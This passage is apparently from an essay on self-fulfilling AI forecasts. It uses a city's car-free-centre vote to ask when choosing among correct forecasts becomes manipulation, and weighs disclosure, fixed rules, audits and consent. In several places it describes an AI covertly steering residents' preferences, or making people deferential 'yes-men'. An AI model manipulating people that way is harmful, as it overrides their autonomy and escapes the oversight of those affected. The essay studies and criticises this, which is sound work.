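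The last feature is *harm*, which usually means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the city, this comparison again depends on whether we count people's preferences before the forecast or after it. Some researchers avoid this question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would also cover a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more, and a forecaster who announces 0.2, which moves support ten points from the baseline.

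Harm matters more for judging how bad manipulation is than for identifying it. Most people would object to a surgeon who tricked a patient into an operation, even if the operation helped her.

### The case against choosing

Heitzig's argument about the founder implies that picking 0.8 is a decision made on grounds that the residents' question didn't supply. The residents cannot treat it as a decision, because they do not know that anyone had a choice. If the council had decided to promote a car-free centre, the residents could have asked for its reasons, organised against it or voted the councillors out. They have no reason to do any of this in response to a forecast, which they will take as information about their neighbours.

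In 1980, Robert Goodin proposed testing for manipulation by asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against what people would presumably want. If 30 per cent of residents want a car-free centre today, announcing 0.8 without explanation is deceptive and goes against what most of them would presumably want. Announcing 0.2 is equally misleading about the alternatives, but it leads to the outcome most residents already favour. Someone who shares Goodin's view would object much less to 0.2, while someone who cares mainly about hidden influence would object to both equally.

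An AI with no aim for the city might still be at fault. Michael Klenk argues that people manipulate when they choose a way of influencing someone without caring whether it reveals good reasons to that person. A forecaster trained only for accuracy fits this description rather well, because its score depends on whether residents do as it forecasts, not on whether they have reason to want a car-free centre.

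*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity. The welfarist reason is that it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who know less. The welfarist reason is weaker than usual in the city, because the AI knows how support will respond and residents don't, and the driver can't tell how he would feel about a car-free street after five years. The Kantian reason still applies in full, because knowing more does not entitle the AI to decide for residents.

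### Some influence is unavoidable

The obvious reply is that the AI has to say something. Defenders of *nudges*, small changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to improve what people choose, make the same argument. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate, and patients are more likely to agree if they hear the survival rate. If she gives both figures, one has to come first. Since she cannot avoid influencing the patient, the argument goes, she does nothing wrong by choosing the wording that helps.

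The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example set in a crowded subway car. Jones is on his way to a job interview and is bound to bump into other passengers. He uses this as cover to push a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse this push.

The example refutes the claim that if some influence is unavoidable, any influence is permissible. It fits the forecaster less well, because Jones could have stood still and bumped people only by accident, while an AI that knows the reaction function foresees the result of anything it might publish. The AI could toss a coin to choose between 0.2 and 0.8, so that nobody steers the city in a particular direction. But a coin toss is a strange way to decide what 600,000 people will want, and residents would still not know that other answers were available.

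Silence also has an effect, because it leaves residents expecting too much support. A forecaster who could correct them may be wrong not to. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, and its opposite is failing to offer counsel that might help. On that view, the right amount of influence is sometimes more than none.

A better defence is that the operator can tell people how the AI chooses. Carroll and colleagues think people can meaningfully consent to influence, as when someone asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Residents might also agree to let a forecast coordinate them, as drivers accept a rule about which side of the road to use.

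Consent is harder to get from a city than from one person. A majority that adopts a rule cannot consent on behalf of the driver, who may not want anyone to change his tastes. Five years after either forecast, four in five residents will have what they want and may well approve of how it came about. That approval is no evidence of whether the choice was fair, so the operator has to ask them before the forecast changes what they want.

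### Cafeterias and central banks

A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level nudges customers towards it. The forecast also leaves every option open and doesn't directly change anyone's costs, but one person can't opt out of all its effects. A customer who notices the fruit can still take a cake, and someone who dislikes the default on an organ donor form can change it by ticking a box. A resident who sees through the forecast can keep her own opinion, but she cannot stop her neighbours from believing the forecast, and shops and bus routes will adapt to what they come to want.

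A nudge is also supposed to help people choose better by their own standards, and most customers would agree that they ought to eat more fruit. The forecast, however, changes the driver's standards.

Central banks are a closer comparison. Under *forward guidance*, a bank announces where it expects its interest rate to go, to influence how much people borrow and spend now. In August 2011, for example, the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep rates near zero until at least the middle of 2013. This could work without deceiving anyone. The bank publishes its aims, and everyone understands that the statement is meant to affect them.

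In 2012, the European Central Bank chose between self-fulfilling outcomes. Investors who feared a break-up of the euro were demanding high interest from Spain and Italy, which made a break-up more likely. The bank's president, Mario Draghi, described this as a bad equilibrium and announced that the bank was ready to buy those countries' bonds. Borrowing costs fell even though the bank bought no bonds under the plan. Opponents in Germany challenged the plan in court, and the European Union's highest court upheld it in 2015.

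This shows that an institution can select an equilibrium openly and still succeed. But the bank had money to back up its announcement, whereas the AI has only its reputation for accuracy. The bank also had a legal mandate, and most people agreed that a financial panic was the worse outcome. The city has not given its AI a mandate to choose between cars and no cars, and its residents would disagree about which was worse.

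### Removing the choice or auditing it

Heitzig wants to remove the AI's choice with a fixed rule for which set to report, and he distinguishes three senses in which such a rule might be called unbiased. It is *agency-neutral* if the system has nothing to select. It is *value-symmetric* if it favours neither high nor low probabilities, so that asking how many residents want to keep the cars would give the same report in reverse. It is *even-handed* if the report includes every figure that would come true if reported alone. His smallest self-consistent set always has the first two properties but may lack the third.

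In the city example, the smallest interval, 20 to 30 per cent, contains neither 50 nor 80 per cent. The AI has exercised no discretion, but a resident who reads this interval learns no more about the alternatives than one who reads a single figure. A resident would get a hint that very different futures were possible only from the even-handed report, 20 to 80 per cent. Heitzig's rule deals with the AI's incentives and intent much better than with covertness.

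The designers also still have discretion. Suppose they know that residents will react to the midpoint of a range. The smallest interval, with a midpoint of 0.25, leads to 22.5 per cent support, while the even-handed interval, with a midpoint of 0.5, leads to 50 per cent. By picking one neutral rule over the other, the designers would change what 275,000 people want.

Bengio and colleagues accept choosing the safer self-consistent forecast, provided that the Scaffold makes the choice by explicit, audited criteria. They think the existence of several such forecasts calls for care in deciding what to publish, but gives the Predictor no reason to pursue hidden goals.

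Their safety argument does not cover people who deploy an honest Predictor for harmful ends, so it would not cover a council or company that used the Predictor's honest answers to pick the future it wanted. An audit helps only if the auditors look for this and someone tells the public what they found, because criteria that engineers can inspect may be hidden from residents.

So both designs could stop the AI from manipulating people but still let its operators do so. An audited choice seems better where people agree about harm, as in a hospital, because refusing to choose could lead to deaths. But Heitzig's reluctance is easier to defend where the forecast changes what people want, because choosing the safer future assumes an agreement about harm that the residents may not have reached.

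Having several fixed points might also be less alarming than either design implies. In an online discussion of AI alignment, one participant argued that human values are bound to have many fixed points, because there are many reasonable ways to model what people want and what they want to want. The participant thought that plenty of these would be good, and that any method presented as finding the single right one must have some part of its design that favours it. In Heitzig's smallest interval, that part is the baseline.

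The other participant worried about starting a process that nobody understands, rather than about the number of fixed points. People who deliberated in isolation for thousands of years would probably reach reasonable conclusions, but a series of language models, each deliberating about how to train the next, might not. Both participants were judging the process more than its outcome. A city could be a good place to live with or without cars, and its residents could still object to how someone made that choice.

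### Four tests and three forecasts

The arguments above suggest four practical tests, which give different results for three versions of the city's forecast.

In the first version, a company that builds tramways runs the AI. It looks up the correct forecasts and publishes the highest one, 80 per cent, without mentioning the others.

In the second case, before anyone has estimated the baseline, residents vote to have the AI start from it and correct its forecast until the forecast stops changing. The AI later publishes a forecast of 20 per cent, along with the rule and the two other figures that would have come true if it had published them instead.

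In the third case, the council tells the AI to choose the correct forecast with the fewest serious road injuries, and the AI publishes 80 per cent with a full explanation. But the councillors had campaigned for a ban on cars, and they picked injuries as the measure after seeing that it favoured 80 per cent and that counting bankruptcies did not. Residents will vote on the ban in five years.

| Test | Tram company | Baseline rule | Injury rule |
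|---|---|---|---|
| Would the choice survive disclosure of the alternatives? | Probably not | Yes, mostly | Uncertain |
| Was the rule fixed before anyone knew its result? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the forecaster gain from the result? | Yes | No | The council does |
| Can those affected reject it? | No | Yes | Only when it is too late |

The disclosure test follows Alan Strudler's suggestion that manipulation affects people only because they don't know how it works. Without the forecast, residents would expect 40 per cent. Suppose those who learn about the alternatives trust the forecast less, so their expectations move only part of the way towards it.

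| How far residents move towards the figure | Support after 0.8 | Support after 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| all the way | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| halfway | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| a quarter of the way | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| not at all | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The tram company has much more to lose from disclosure than a forecaster who announces 0.2, because support would be 50 points lower if residents stopped believing its figure altogether. But an announcement of 0.8 can still come true after disclosure. Residents may know that it was one of three possible figures and still expect their neighbours to follow it, as people follow any convenient signal. If they follow it knowingly, the charge of hidden influence no longer applies.

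Disclosure can even remove the choice, because the city has only one correct forecast if disclosure leaves residents moving less than two thirds of the way towards any figure. An AI that plans to explain its forecast should therefore work out which figures would be correct with the explanation attached. Researchers could measure the explanation's effect by giving some people only the figure and others both. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* takes a similar approach with chatbots, using changes in people's beliefs to test whether an interface that reveals manipulation can counteract it.

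Fixing the rule in advance prevents an operator from picking a future first and finding a principle for it afterwards, as the council did with road injuries. Passing this test is a matter of degree, because an operator can often guess which future a rule will favor. Anyone could have guessed, for example, that a measure based on injuries would count against cars. A council that wanted to pass the test could commit to several measures and their weights before the AI made any estimates, or let people with opposing views about cars agree on them.

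One can test whether the forecaster gains by checking how much the result depends on what the forecaster wants. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* proposes a general version of this test, in which an AI system learns human values honestly if the values people end up with don't depend sensitively on the values the AI started with. If the tram company became a car maker, it would publish 0.2 instead of 0.8, and 600,000 people would want something different. The baseline rule would give 0.2 regardless of who ran it.

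The same proposal includes a counterexample to its own test. An AI might turn people into yes-men who agree to whatever it suggests. This would be useful to an AI with almost any values, so the result would not depend on which values it had. In the city, residents would become so deferential that every forecast came true. The AI could then obtain any share it liked and would still pass the test. A well-meaning operator could also pass the test and still be manipulating people, because it is possible to manipulate people for their own good.

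Residents have to hold the right to reject a choice collectively, since no one can opt out of what the neighbours believe. The tram company's readers cannot reject a choice they don't know about. Under the injury rule, residents know everything but vote only after five years, when 80 per cent of them will want the cars gone. The council hides nothing, but the vote gives residents no real chance to refuse, so this is closer to an abuse of the council's power than to manipulation. Voting before publication would give residents that chance, although it would leave the decision to people who have never lived with a car-free centre.
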